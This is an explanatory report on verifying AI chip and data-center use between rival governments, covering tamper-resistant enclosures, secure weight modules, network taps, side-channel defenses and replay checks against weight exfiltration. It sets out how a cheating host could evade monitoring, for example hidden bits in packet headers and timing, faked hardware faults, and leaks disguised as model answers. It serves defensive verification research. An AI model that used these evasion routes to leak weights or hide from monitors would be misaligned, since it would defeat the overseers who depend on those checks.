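Much of the existing research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, according to O'Gara and colleagues. By contrast, an NVIDIA B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so a rack of 72 can give off about 86 kilowatts. A tamper-resistant enclosure has to let all that heat out while keeping intruders from getting in.

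An enclosure wall between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If designers cool the chip with air, the enclosure needs openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path to the chip. With liquid cooling, the coolant could stay in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

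Data also has to pass through the enclosure wall. NVIDIA's H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory and up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighboring chips. At the chip-to-chip rate, a two-terabyte checkpoint would pass through in just over two seconds, so anything that crosses the boundary needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encryption would take the equivalent of 3% of the chip's computing power for traffic between chips and 11% for traffic with memory. Putting the memory inside the enclosure would avoid the larger of these overheads. Enclosing several chips together would also avoid encrypting much of the traffic between them.

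Larger enclosures are harder to maintain, however. If 1% of chips fail each year, independently, an enclosure with eight chips has about an 8% chance of a failure within a year, and one with 72 chips has just over a 50% chance. Opening the enclosure for a repair would interrupt the record that inspectors rely on. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting spare chips instead. With three spares, the chance of running short within a year would fall below 1%. Using spares is easier in racks where the chips connect through central switches than in Google's grid layouts, where a failed chip complicates the routing of data around it.

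False alarms would also be frequent in a large cluster. If each chip's enclosure raised one every hundred years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could interfere with training. A false alarm that disabled the chip would also be expensive. Frequent false alarms could also help a cheating host, because inspectors who see three a day may dismiss a real intrusion as another fault.

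### Prototypes and test results

Researchers have tested some of the parts. *Anti Tamper Radio* (2022) describes a sensor that sends radio waves through a metal case and monitors how they travel. In experiments with standard 19-inch servers, it detected needles as thin as 0.1 millimeters once they were 16 millimeters inside the case. Those experiments took place under ideal conditions, unlike those in a data center, where many fans are running. Petrie and Aarne report that tests of a radio prototype they reviewed used only metal probes.

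The startup TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that the product prevents nanometer-scale modifications to AI chips and stops attackers from stealing weights. A rival government would want independent experts to try to break into an enclosure before it relied on that description.

Attempts to destroy chips in response to tampering have had mixed results. The BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports eight tests on GPUs. About half destroyed the chip, while the others left it intact, dislodged it or had an unclear effect. According to the talk, the method works when engineers set it up correctly. Operators would still need permits and safety procedures, and a chip that survives might retain its secrets.

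Petrie and Aarne judge that the best enclosures are very difficult to get around but that states can probably do it. They found it hard to estimate the cost per device, which matters a great deal to the custody of chips. If breaking into each enclosure costs $1 million, freeing a cluster of 100,000 chips from monitoring would cost a host $100 billion, while extracting the weights from a single enclosure that holds the whole model would cost only $1 million.

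### One device to store and run the model

A secure weight module would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary. Gekker and colleagues describe the design in a July 2026 agenda. The module would take in prompts and return answers, but its hardware would have no operation that outputs the weights. Banks use similar devices to sign payments with a stored key without revealing it.

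A trusted execution environment is part of an ordinary processor that can run any program. Its security depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. A secure weight module, by contrast, would have no operating system or drivers, and its chip could perform only the few operations needed to run a model. The chip would store the weights in memory that it can write only once. Prompts and answers would stay in a separate memory, connected to the first only by fixed circuits. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything else.

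Such a chip does much less than a general-purpose one, so engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its design keeps the weights inside. A rival would then have to trust fewer components, though it would still have to trust the factory to build the chip as designed.

Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop. They expect the complete module to be several years from production and suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%. They also point out that someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation without opening the module.

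The module ranked eighth in importance and missed the list of the ten most cost-effective priorities. To produce these rankings, researchers at RAND and the AI security company Irregular first interviewed five experts. They then held a workshop for 14 people, half of them from industry and the rest from government and civil society, who rated projects for importance on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the efforts already under way. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

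importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The paper converted the importance ratings to points before averaging them, with a 5 worth 100 points, a 4 worth 10, a 3 worth 1, a 2 worth 0 and a 1 worth −10. A single 5 counted as much as ten 4s, so a few top ratings could raise a project's average considerably. The module averaged 35.5 points, compared with 46.9 for the top priority, a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI. Its cost-effectiveness score was only 0.03, while a hub for security resources, which is far easier to set up, scored 2.29. The panel was small and judged what would improve AI security in general. Convincing a rival government is harder, although the paper mentions international verification as a possible use.

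### Where the weights come from

Gekker and colleagues propose a chip that can run a model but not train one. The weights have to be produced on another machine, so the module, like attested chips, can't rule out a copy made before the weights were loaded.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends that the US government build small pilot sites that would likewise run models but not carry out the main training. One purpose would be to protect models that prove critical only after companies have trained them. Moving a model to such a site would make later theft harder, but a rival would still want to know who had access to the weights beforehand.

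Creating the weights inside the boundary requires enclosing a training cluster, so the module becomes a building. It also loses its minimal interface, because the weights could leave whenever staff save checkpoints, change the code or replace failed chips.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed draft requirements for secure facilities called "weight enclaves". These contain every system with direct access to the model weights, including those used to train, run and study the model. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network connection to other enclaves. Staff must test and sign all code before it runs in an enclave, and nobody may program interactively inside. The draft also calls for tamper protection around the processors' computing cores, because a chip has to decrypt data before it can compute with it.

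Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current chips have no defense against a series of permitted operations that together leak the weights. Training would probably make this weakness worse, since it needs more kinds of operation than running a finished model does. Large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted drives, which Thiergart and colleagues say might make training across several sites infeasible. Each drive would also be another copy of the weights. A verifier would have to either track every drive and rule out copying on the way, or be sure that nobody could decrypt the drives outside an enclave.

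### From RAND's security levels to written standards

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that RAND introduced in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level is meant to stop more capable attackers than the one below it. Level 2, as Nevo describes it, protects against opportunistic professionals but not against criminal syndicates or insiders. Level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. In 2025 Nevo wrote that no existing facility or security plan could defend leading AI systems against such states while allowing the systems to be fully used, and that the US government had not shared some of its anti-tamper technology.

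RAND's levels are still in use, and several groups are turning them into formal standards. A March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adds level 5 requirements to an existing US catalog of security controls. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The nonprofit task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. A July 2026 workshop agenda from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) lists a RAND talk on a level 3 standard and another on the level 5 draft. NIST also published its own draft that month, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations.

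Like other security measures designed against thieves, these standards do little to convince a rival that the host has kept no extra copy. A company could meet every requirement and still make a copy on its government's orders. Under the level 5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the secure areas, so foreign inspectors would probably need an exception to install surveillance equipment.

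### Splitting the keys between rivals

If one party holds the keys that decrypt the weights, the rival has to trust that party. Gekker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor manages the keys by default in trusted execution environments, and that secure weight modules may need a different arrangement.

One option is to split a key into two shares, each useless alone. The device can do this one digit at a time. If a digit of the key is 7, the device might pick 9 at random for the first share. The second share then gets 8, because 9 + 8 = 17 and the device keeps only the last digit. Someone who has only the 9 learns nothing about the key's digit, which could still be anything from 0 to 9.

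The level 5 draft suggests splitting keys in this way within one company, so that no employee can act on the weights alone. Two employees might both obey an order to copy the weights, but two rival governments would have little reason to conspire. If a module generated the key itself and gave one share to the host and one to the rival, neither could decrypt a backup drive alone. The rival would not need to worry about encrypted copies as long as it guarded its own share, the module had generated the key without a backdoor, and nobody had broken into a module.

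The last condition matters because a running module has to put the key together, or at least hold the weights in readable form, so a host that defeated the enclosure would no longer need the rival's share. Splitting the key also does not protect any readable copy made before the weights were encrypted.

It would also let the rival veto a restart. If the host's modules lost power and needed both shares to restart, the rival could keep them off by withholding its share. Few governments would accept that for a model their economy or military depended on. The two sides could give a third share to a neutral body and let any two shares restart the modules. The rival could then not block a restart alone, but it would have to trust the neutral body not to help the host secretly.

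Shared control is more practical for software updates. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance approve it. If both rivals had to approve, the host could not quietly install a version that exported the weights. Either rival could delay a needed repair by refusing, but the existing software would keep running. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, which would let each rival supply one.

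### Weights built into the chip

A host could also build the weights into the hardware. The factory would turn each weight into a fixed pattern of circuitry, so the chip could run only that model. The finished chip would need no weight file, and making another working copy would require manufacturing more chips. Inspectors could number the chips as they left the factory and count them later, much as they count nuclear fuel assemblies. If one chip could hold 100 billion weights, a working copy of a trillion-weight model would need ten chips.

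Someone with a chip might still recover the weights by reading its circuitry. O'Gara and colleagues note that scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's design, are becoming cheaper. An attacker would probably have to remove the chip's layers one at a time to see them all. This would destroy the chip, so the next count would be one short, whereas a thief who copies a drive can put the original back. But the count would reveal the loss only afterwards, and by then the attacker could be running the recovered weights on ordinary chips.

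The host would also have to make new chips to correct or improve the model. That might be acceptable for a model it planned to leave unchanged for years, but not for one it expected to replace within months.

The weights also exist as ordinary data before they become circuitry. After training, engineers convert them into a design file for making the masks, the stencils that print circuits onto silicon. Inspectors could count the masks and watch them being destroyed. The design file is harder to control because the designers, the mask maker and the factory may each have a copy and several backups. Anyone with the file could extract the weights and run the model on other hardware. To support a uniqueness claim, the host would have to keep training, chip design and mask-making under unbroken containment, and then show that nobody had kept the file.

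## Network taps around an AI cluster

A verifier can also monitor a cluster through its network cables. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable, so the verifier does not need to open the machines or trust what their chips report.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world and send hashes of all traffic to the verifier. The hashes would help a host support its claim that its cluster did only the declared work and that no other results left through the cables. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya has also drafted a larger reference system that uses such taps to collect evidence and adds a guarded room for checking it. Nobody has yet built either design in full.

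### One packet's path through the gateway

Data cross a network in packets. Each has a payload, which is the content, and headers, which tell the network where to send it. Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in a monitored data center:

1. The question arrives encrypted. Equipment at the edge of the site decrypts it and passes it to the gateway device, which has the only connection to the AI chips.
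2. The device overwrites any header fields in which someone could hide a message.
3. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule.
4. It computes a hash over the payloads of a group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier. The host keeps the payloads.
5. The packet reaches the chips, and the model's answer goes out through the same steps.

Packet headers need cleaning because the sender chooses some of their values and can hide data in them. A computer that opens a connection typically picks a port number from about 28,000 options, which can encode almost 15 bits. At a thousand new connections a second, a compromised host could send out about 160 megabytes a day. That is enough to leak a page of text in a couple of seconds, though a two-terabyte checkpoint would take 34 years.

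The device has to give some fields random values, because outsiders can hijack connections whose numbers they can predict. But whoever chose those values could hide a message in them, so the host and the verifier each supply a random number. They first exchange hashes of their numbers, so that neither can change its number after seeing the other's. Then they reveal the numbers and combine them, for example by writing a 1 wherever their binary digits differ and a 0 elsewhere. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

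A host could also encode messages in the timing and order of its packets. On a 100-gigabit link, up to 625,000 small packets fit into a hundredth of a second, so the number the host sends in that time could encode about 19 bits. The order in which it mixes packets from different customers could encode far more. To prevent this, the device would send a fixed number of packets per connection in each interval, in an order that the host doesn't choose.

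A host could still leak information by faking hardware failures and choosing when each answer breaks off. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that this could leak roughly a kilobit a day from a cluster of 200,000 chips. Much more could leak through the wording of the model's answers, which the gateway does not clean.

### Choosing what to hash and what to keep

The two sides have to agree on how much data each hash covers. If each hash covered a single packet, the verifier would have to store an enormous number of them, but if it covered a month of data, the host would have to reproduce a month's work to answer a single challenge.

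Very small groups also weaken secrecy. A hash doesn't reveal the data, but someone who can list all the likely inputs can hash each one and look for a match. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of around 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could read every answer by hashing 200,000 possibilities in advance. Longer groups quickly make this impractical. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues assume that about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, and that a specialized chip could try 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. That is enough to guess almost seven tokens in a row, so they recommend at least ten per packet, or a hash that covers many packets.

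The host has to store everything the verifier might later ask about. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second would send out about 40 gigabytes a second if every token traveled in its own 200-byte wrapper. Storing a year of that output would take 1.26 million terabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. Sending several tokens together and compressing the files would greatly reduce the storage needed.

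### How each side watches the other's device

The verifier relies on the hashes, so it supplies the processor that computes them. That processor handles the host's traffic in readable form, so the host will worry that the processor sends out more than hashes.

An optical splitter divides the light in a fiber so that two parties receive the same signal. The simplest kind is made of fused glass fibers and contains no chip, so inspectors can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory and leave a replacement. One splitter gives the host a copy of everything the verifier's processor sends. Since the host has the original traffic, it can compute the same hashes itself and check that the processor sent nothing else.

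The verifier's processor could still hide a message in the exact timing or wavelength of its light. To prevent this, the host adds a relay that converts the light into an electrical signal and sends out new light on the relay's own schedule. The relay could alter a hash, so a second splitter after it returns a copy of its output to the verifier's processor, which compares the copy with what it sent.

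Each side therefore has to trust only its own chips and the glass. Unlike warhead inspectors, neither side has to prove that the other's electronics work as claimed. A rival also doesn't have to trust NVIDIA, which signed attestation would require.

The verifier learns roughly how busy the site is from the number of hashes. Its processor could also leak a little information through deliberate errors, since a wrong hash at an agreed moment conveys one bit. Cankaya suggests the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

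### The guarded room

The hashes are only useful if someone checks them against the data. In Cankaya's system, the verifier picks some of the stored hashes at random and challenges the host to produce the matching records. The host takes those records into a room inside its own data center, so they never leave the site.

The room has no network connection apart from a few controlled links. The verifier's challenges enter through a one-way link, with a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other. Inside are at least three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They come from different suppliers and run different software, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Each does the same work:

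1. It hashes the host's records and compares the results with the challenged hashes.
2. It reassembles the packets and compares them with the host's account of what the cluster was doing.
3. It carries out a replay, which means running the declared computation again to see whether it gives the recorded output.
4. It checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list.

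The clusters then compare their conclusions. If the conclusions match, the room releases a minimal result, which may be just a list of the hashes that passed.

Replaying a large model takes powerful chips, which are the hardest to trust. Cankaya proposes that each side use a simple computer it trusts to supervise a fast, untrusted one. The simple computer passes the inputs to the fast one, withholds the output the host claimed, and compares the two outputs itself. Because a compromised AI chip doesn't have the expected answer, it can't fake a match and has to do the computation.

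The host fails the challenge if it can't produce a record or the record doesn't match its hash. This gives it less room to stall than Iran had with its sealed recordings, although the verifier still won't know what a missing record contained. If the record matches but the replay gives a different output, the host may have lied about the work, or there may be a technical fault. If the clusters in the room disagree with each other, no output leaves the room and the disagreement prompts an investigation. Cankaya doesn't specify what an investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question.

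The room also creates a new risk for the host, because the verifier controls computers in it that handle model weights and customers' data. Even a leak of a few bits could matter. A room of about three racks is easier to guard than a whole data center, but a country with many sites would need many rooms. If several sites shared a room, confidential records would have to travel between buildings.

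### What random checks can catch

Suppose a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one record in 1,000 is false and the verifier checks 3,000, it has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false record (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

| Records checked | Chance of a catch if 1 in 100 is false | Chance of a catch if 1 in 1,000 is false |
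|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% |

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a verifier needs no more checks for a huge cluster than for a small one if the same share of records is false. But it assumes that a check always recognizes a false record. If checks recognized only half of them, 3,000 checks would give a 78% chance of catching one, and the verifier would need about 6,000 for a 95% chance.

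The method works well against a host that cheats steadily, for example by using part of its cluster every day for secret research. It is weaker against a single theft of weights. At 40 gigabytes a second, a two-terabyte checkpoint disguised as ordinary answers would take up only 50 seconds of traffic. If the verifier spread 3,000 checks over a year's records, it would have about a 0.5% chance of checking any of those seconds. With 3,000 checks on every day's records, the chance rises to 82%. A verifier therefore has to sample far more often to catch a theft of weights than to detect a large undeclared project.

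Cankaya hopes zero-knowledge proofs will eventually replace the guarded room. These mathematical proofs show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing anything else about it. One published system took 803 seconds on a single AI chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of that day's requests broke the rules. But these proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips work with rounded fractions, and researchers still have to find a practical way to reproduce the rounding inside a proof.

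### Why a secret cheater is easier to deter

In computer security, an attacker can usually try again after every failure, so the defender has to stop every attempt. Cankaya argues that an arms agreement reverses this. A state that wants to remain in the agreement while breaking it has to stay hidden, so getting caught once can ruin its plan. Cryptographers call such a cheater a covert adversary. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the expected gain.

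If each attempt to cheat has a 10% chance of being discovered, a host that cheats once will probably go undetected, but one that cheats 20 times has only a 12% chance of staying hidden. The verifier can also add other kinds of monitoring, and the host has to evade all of them every time.

This argument has several problems. A host can build a copy of the monitoring system and practice on it in private, as Cankaya acknowledges, so its first real attempt may be well rehearsed. Stealing weights may require only one success. And a government that no longer cares about getting caught, like North Korea in 2002, won't be deterred.

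False alarms could weaken deterrence too. A check could fail because of a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If one check in 10,000 failed by accident, a verifier making 3,000 a day would see about two false alarms a week. A commenter on Cankaya's draft on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a cheater could hide violations among such alarms as the verifier got used to ignoring anomalies. The risk is greatest where AI software judges whether a use was forbidden, because that judgment is less clear-cut than comparing two hashes. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on steps for deciding whether a failed check was a fault or a violation. He doesn't specify those steps in the draft, and without them a cheater could reasonably expect to explain away an alarm.

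### Guards, seals and cameras for every other way out

A tap monitors only the cable it is attached to. If someone runs a second fiber through a wall or carries a drive out of the door, every hash will still look correct. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues state that their whole design depends on the gateway being the only way for data to leave, and they leave it to physical security to ensure this.

Protecting the taps resembles nuclear containment and surveillance. In Cankaya's system, someone has to continuously monitor who enters the data center, what equipment they touch, the cables around the taps and the outer perimeter. Inspectors also examine randomly chosen splitters, sensors and seals. Cankaya expects seals alone won't stop a state, so cameras or guards must also watch the equipment. The guards and inspectors should come from different backgrounds and watch each other, because either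 side might try to recruit them.

So the rival still has to trust people. After a lapse in custody, inspectors could check that the cables were in place, but not what data had left the cluster in the meantime.

Data can also leave a building without a cable or a courier. Electronic equipment gives off radio waves, and a hidden device could send signals as sound, as vibrations in metal and water pipes, or along the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the result of a three-week research sprint, surveys these routes and proposes a combination of defenses:

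- Metal enclosures around groups of racks would block most radio waves and airborne sound.
- Filters would remove unwanted signals from the power lines.
- Air gaps and flexible mounts would interrupt vibrations, and a break in the water column would do the same for coolant.
- Jammers would fill the remaining channels with noise, while sensors listened for signals that shouldn't be there.
- Unannounced inspections would look for transmitters and hidden fibers.

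The verifier can still use its sensors despite the jammers. It generates the noise, so it can subtract that noise from the sensor readings, or switch the jammers off for brief moments that the host can't predict.

The amount of noise required follows from a formula in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

Here *C* is the highest possible data rate in bits per second, *B* is the range of frequencies available, *S* is the signal strength and *N* is the noise strength. With a range of one gigahertz, the verifier can hold the rate to one kilobit per second by keeping the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Shielding reduces *S* and jamming increases *N*, so using one reduces how much of the other is needed.

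MIRI aims to limit leaks to a few kilobits a second, because blocking them entirely would cost far more. At five kilobits a second, a two-terabyte checkpoint would take about a century to leak, while a 32-byte encryption key would take a twentieth of a second. The limit therefore protects large weight files well but provides almost no support for a claim that depends on keeping a key inside the building.

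The parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. That excludes the guards and the most thorough inspections, in which experts take racks apart. At $4 million a rack, inspecting ten could destroy $40 million of equipment. The survey leaves open whether even these inspections would reliably find components that a state had hidden during manufacture, and it recommends building a prototype and having experts attack it before anyone relies on the design.

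### What the taps would cost

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on a data center's outside links would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data center itself. The estimate starts with a group of 256 NVIDIA chips that answers customers' questions and sends out less than one gigabit a second. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits a second. The estimate allows for 100 times as much, in case real traffic is much heavier. Handling that would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. The data center used for comparison, xAI's Colossus 1, cost about $9.3 billion.

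The $885,000 estimate covers only materials. It excludes engineering, installation, guards, the guarded room and the host's storage, any of which could cost more than the taps. It also assumes that most of the traffic is text. Nobody has published a breakdown of what enters and leaves a large AI data center, and Cankaya treats the makeup of that traffic as an open question.

Traffic inside the cluster is much heavier than at its edge, since the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. Tapping the links to storage would add about 0.3% to 0.5% to the cost of the data center. Tapping the optical links between chips would add about 0.2% to 1.5%, and those taps could only take random samples. The extra expense might be worthwhile because a tap at the edge can make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the cluster but can't stop the work. Taps inside would record some of that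 work, although many of the shortest links are copper, which a glass splitter can't tap.

Moving a model between sites is harder for the scheme to handle. A company may train a model in one data center and serve it to customers from another, so a complete copy of the weights has to pass through the gateway. A reader of the LessWrong draft suggested requiring each outgoing hash at one monitored site to match an incoming hash at another. This would show the copy reached its declared destination, but inspectors would also have to secure the cable between the sites, which may run for hundreds of kilometers. Taps also can't detect copies that left before the taps were installed, or a data center that the host never declared. Cankaya agrees that secret data centers are an important problem, but leaves them to other measures.

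### What exists so far

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was strengthening the controls that separate its riskier work from the internet. Clusters with fewer outside connections would be easier to fit with taps. But a foreign government could not rely on these controls as evidence, because OpenAI runs them itself to protect its research environment.

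Many parts for a gateway are already in use elsewhere. The German stock exchange uses 60 taps to record and timestamp trading traffic, and university researchers have built a device that cleans headers at 100 gigabits a second. Those systems serve a single owner who trusts the equipment, so the mutual checks between host and verifier would be new. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have only a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

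In *Network Traffic Hashing*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design tested the hashing step on a server with 32 processor cores and a 400-gigabit link. The two fastest methods could hash all the traffic when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but no method could when they were 512 bytes or less. A specialized NVIDIA network card, which would take up much less space than a server, reached only about 162 gigabits a second.

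Another drawback of the two fastest methods for the gateway is that computing a fingerprint requires a secret key. The host would need the key to check the verifier's processor, but neither method is designed to stop someone who knows the key from creating two different records with the same fingerprint. The one keyless method tested kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes. Programmable chips may solve this. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate that a chip costing about $4,000 could run a suitable method at 410 gigabits a second, and Amodo Design plans to build a prototype of this kind. The firm considers exactly what to hash the most important open question, because the host must be able to reproduce it later.

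Amodo is also building a pilot that combines taps with replay on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. That piece was written after the industry statement of July 2026 and gives no results from the pilot.

*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, from the startup Lucid Computing, describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, using two servers with eight H100 chips each. The equipment will check where the chips are, what they are being used for and which model they have loaded. It will record measurements of the network traffic without keeping the contents, so a verifier couldn't later challenge the host to reproduce a particular answer.

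The testbed's most useful feature is its red team, a group of experts who try to defeat the system. The institute sets the test plan without showing it to Lucid, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. To pass, the system must detect an unauthorized move of the chips and any network traffic above an approved limit, and estimate computing work from power use to within 10%. Lucid must also fix every serious vulnerability the team finds. Lucid Computing separately offers researchers free use of a test cage in a data center in Sunnyvale, California, but its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists only one cabinet there and does not guarantee any AI chips.

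The red team has not yet published any results. Lucid Computing says the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips. It considers the hardest parts to be the number of devices required and proving that workers installed each one correctly. It cites an assessment in which Amodo rates work on installing taps, and on physical security and audits, as not on track and reports that nobody has started red-team tests of replay.

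## Output limits and replay to detect leaking weights

A model that serves users has to send out answers, so nobody can completely seal the machines that run it. Network taps can record everything that leaves, but the record doesn't show whether an ordinary-looking answer also carries hidden data. Someone who controls the machines could use the answers to smuggle out the weights a little at a time.

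*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) argues that defenders have two advantages. Weights are very large, so a cap on outgoing data can slow a theft. Anyone who can run the same model can also largely predict its output, so a trusted machine can check whether an answer is genuine.

### A cap on outgoing data

In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun limiting how fast data could flow out of the secure environments that hold its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these "egress bandwidth controls" as preliminary. The company hoped to lower the limits until even an intruder with deep access to its systems would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. Security systems could block a transfer when they detected unusual traffic. Setting the limits had already forced staff to work out how data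 was leaving, which made them better at detecting intrusions. The document gives no figure for the limits, and it excludes state attackers from the threats these protections are meant to stop.

It also suggests that Anthropic may eventually have to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 the company doubted this would be feasible within one or two years. By October 19 it was more optimistic. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap says the company has built prototypes of isolated working environments and plans to run models in such environments "in the near future". The prototypes mainly tested how much isolating the environments would slow work, and did not include physical security to match. The public roadmap leaves out some details of current protections to avoid helping attackers, and gives no figure for the egress limits.

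A cap on outgoing data works well where little data needs to leave, but a busy model sends out a lot. A company would have to limit outgoing data to about 63 kilobytes a second for a two-terabyte checkpoint to take a year to steal. Eight chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each would use up that allowance, at roughly four bytes of text per token. A company with 200,000 chips serving customers would have to set its cap thousands of times higher, and a thief who stayed within the normal volume of answers would never reach it.

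The benefit of slowing a leak depends on what defenders can do with the extra time. Rinberg and colleagues note that a very fast leak may be over before anyone can intervene, while one that takes days or weeks gives a security team a chance to stop it. If the leak takes months or years, the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

### Running a sampled answer again

Replay can detect some hidden data that stays within the cap. At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random, favoring those with high scores. The random numbers come from a seed, so rerunning the model with the same weights, question, settings and seed should produce the same tokens.

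Rinberg and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. A server between the model and its users logs each question, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and code.
2. A separate, trusted machine picks some of the logged answers at random.
3. It reads each question and answer in a single pass and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position, given the tokens before it.
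4. It compares those tokens with the ones that the users received, and staff investigate any significant differences.

Reading an answer in one pass is typically three to ten times faster than generating it. It also keeps one small difference from spoiling the rest of the comparison. If the trusted machine wrote its own answer and chose a different word early on, everything after that word might differ too.

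The verifier needs the seed because, without it, they could check only whether the model might plausibly have given an answer, and a model might plausibly give an enormous number of different answers. In tests reported in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the seed was shared. Where the tokens differed, there were usually only two or three candidates.

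Replay also provides evidence that a given machine runs a given model. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Some other methods compare the model's internal values instead of its output tokens. These methods can confirm that the model processed a text but not that it generated the text, so an answer from another source could pass.

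### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which it rounds to 101.

AI chips do billions of such additions. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many users' requests the machine is processing together. Some models, called mixture-of-experts models, send each token through only part of the network, and other users' requests can affect which part. A rounding difference usually has no effect on the answer because one token is clearly ahead, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks.

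These effects are common enough to make a simple comparison unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing its top-scoring token, and gave 80 different answers. Rinberg and colleagues ran a similar test with a fixed seed on OpenAI's 4o-mini, and about 5% of the points they mapped in its answers led to two different next tokens. When they ran a Llama model on their own machine, only 0.2% of points branched at all, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the way companies run their models.

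A detector therefore needs to know how far honest machines typically differ. Karvonen and colleagues give each token a score:

difference = (score of the token the verifier expected) − (score of the token the user received).

Both scores include the random numbers from the seed. If the tokens match, the difference between the scores is zero. If the tokens differ but their scores are almost tied, the difference is small and rounding is a likely explanation. A large difference is more suspicious. The verifier collects these differences from trusted machines to establish a normal range, then looks for answers, or groups of answers, that fall outside it. The range gets wider if the verifier has to accept several types of chip. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from two types of NVIDIA chip, small changes to the settings of one Qwen model became harder to detect.

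### How much could pass a check

Rinberg and colleagues used these comparisons to calculate an upper limit on how much information could leak. If the verifier would accept any of *k* tokens at a position, that position can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of hidden information, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two. Without the check, a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens could send about 17 bits per token.

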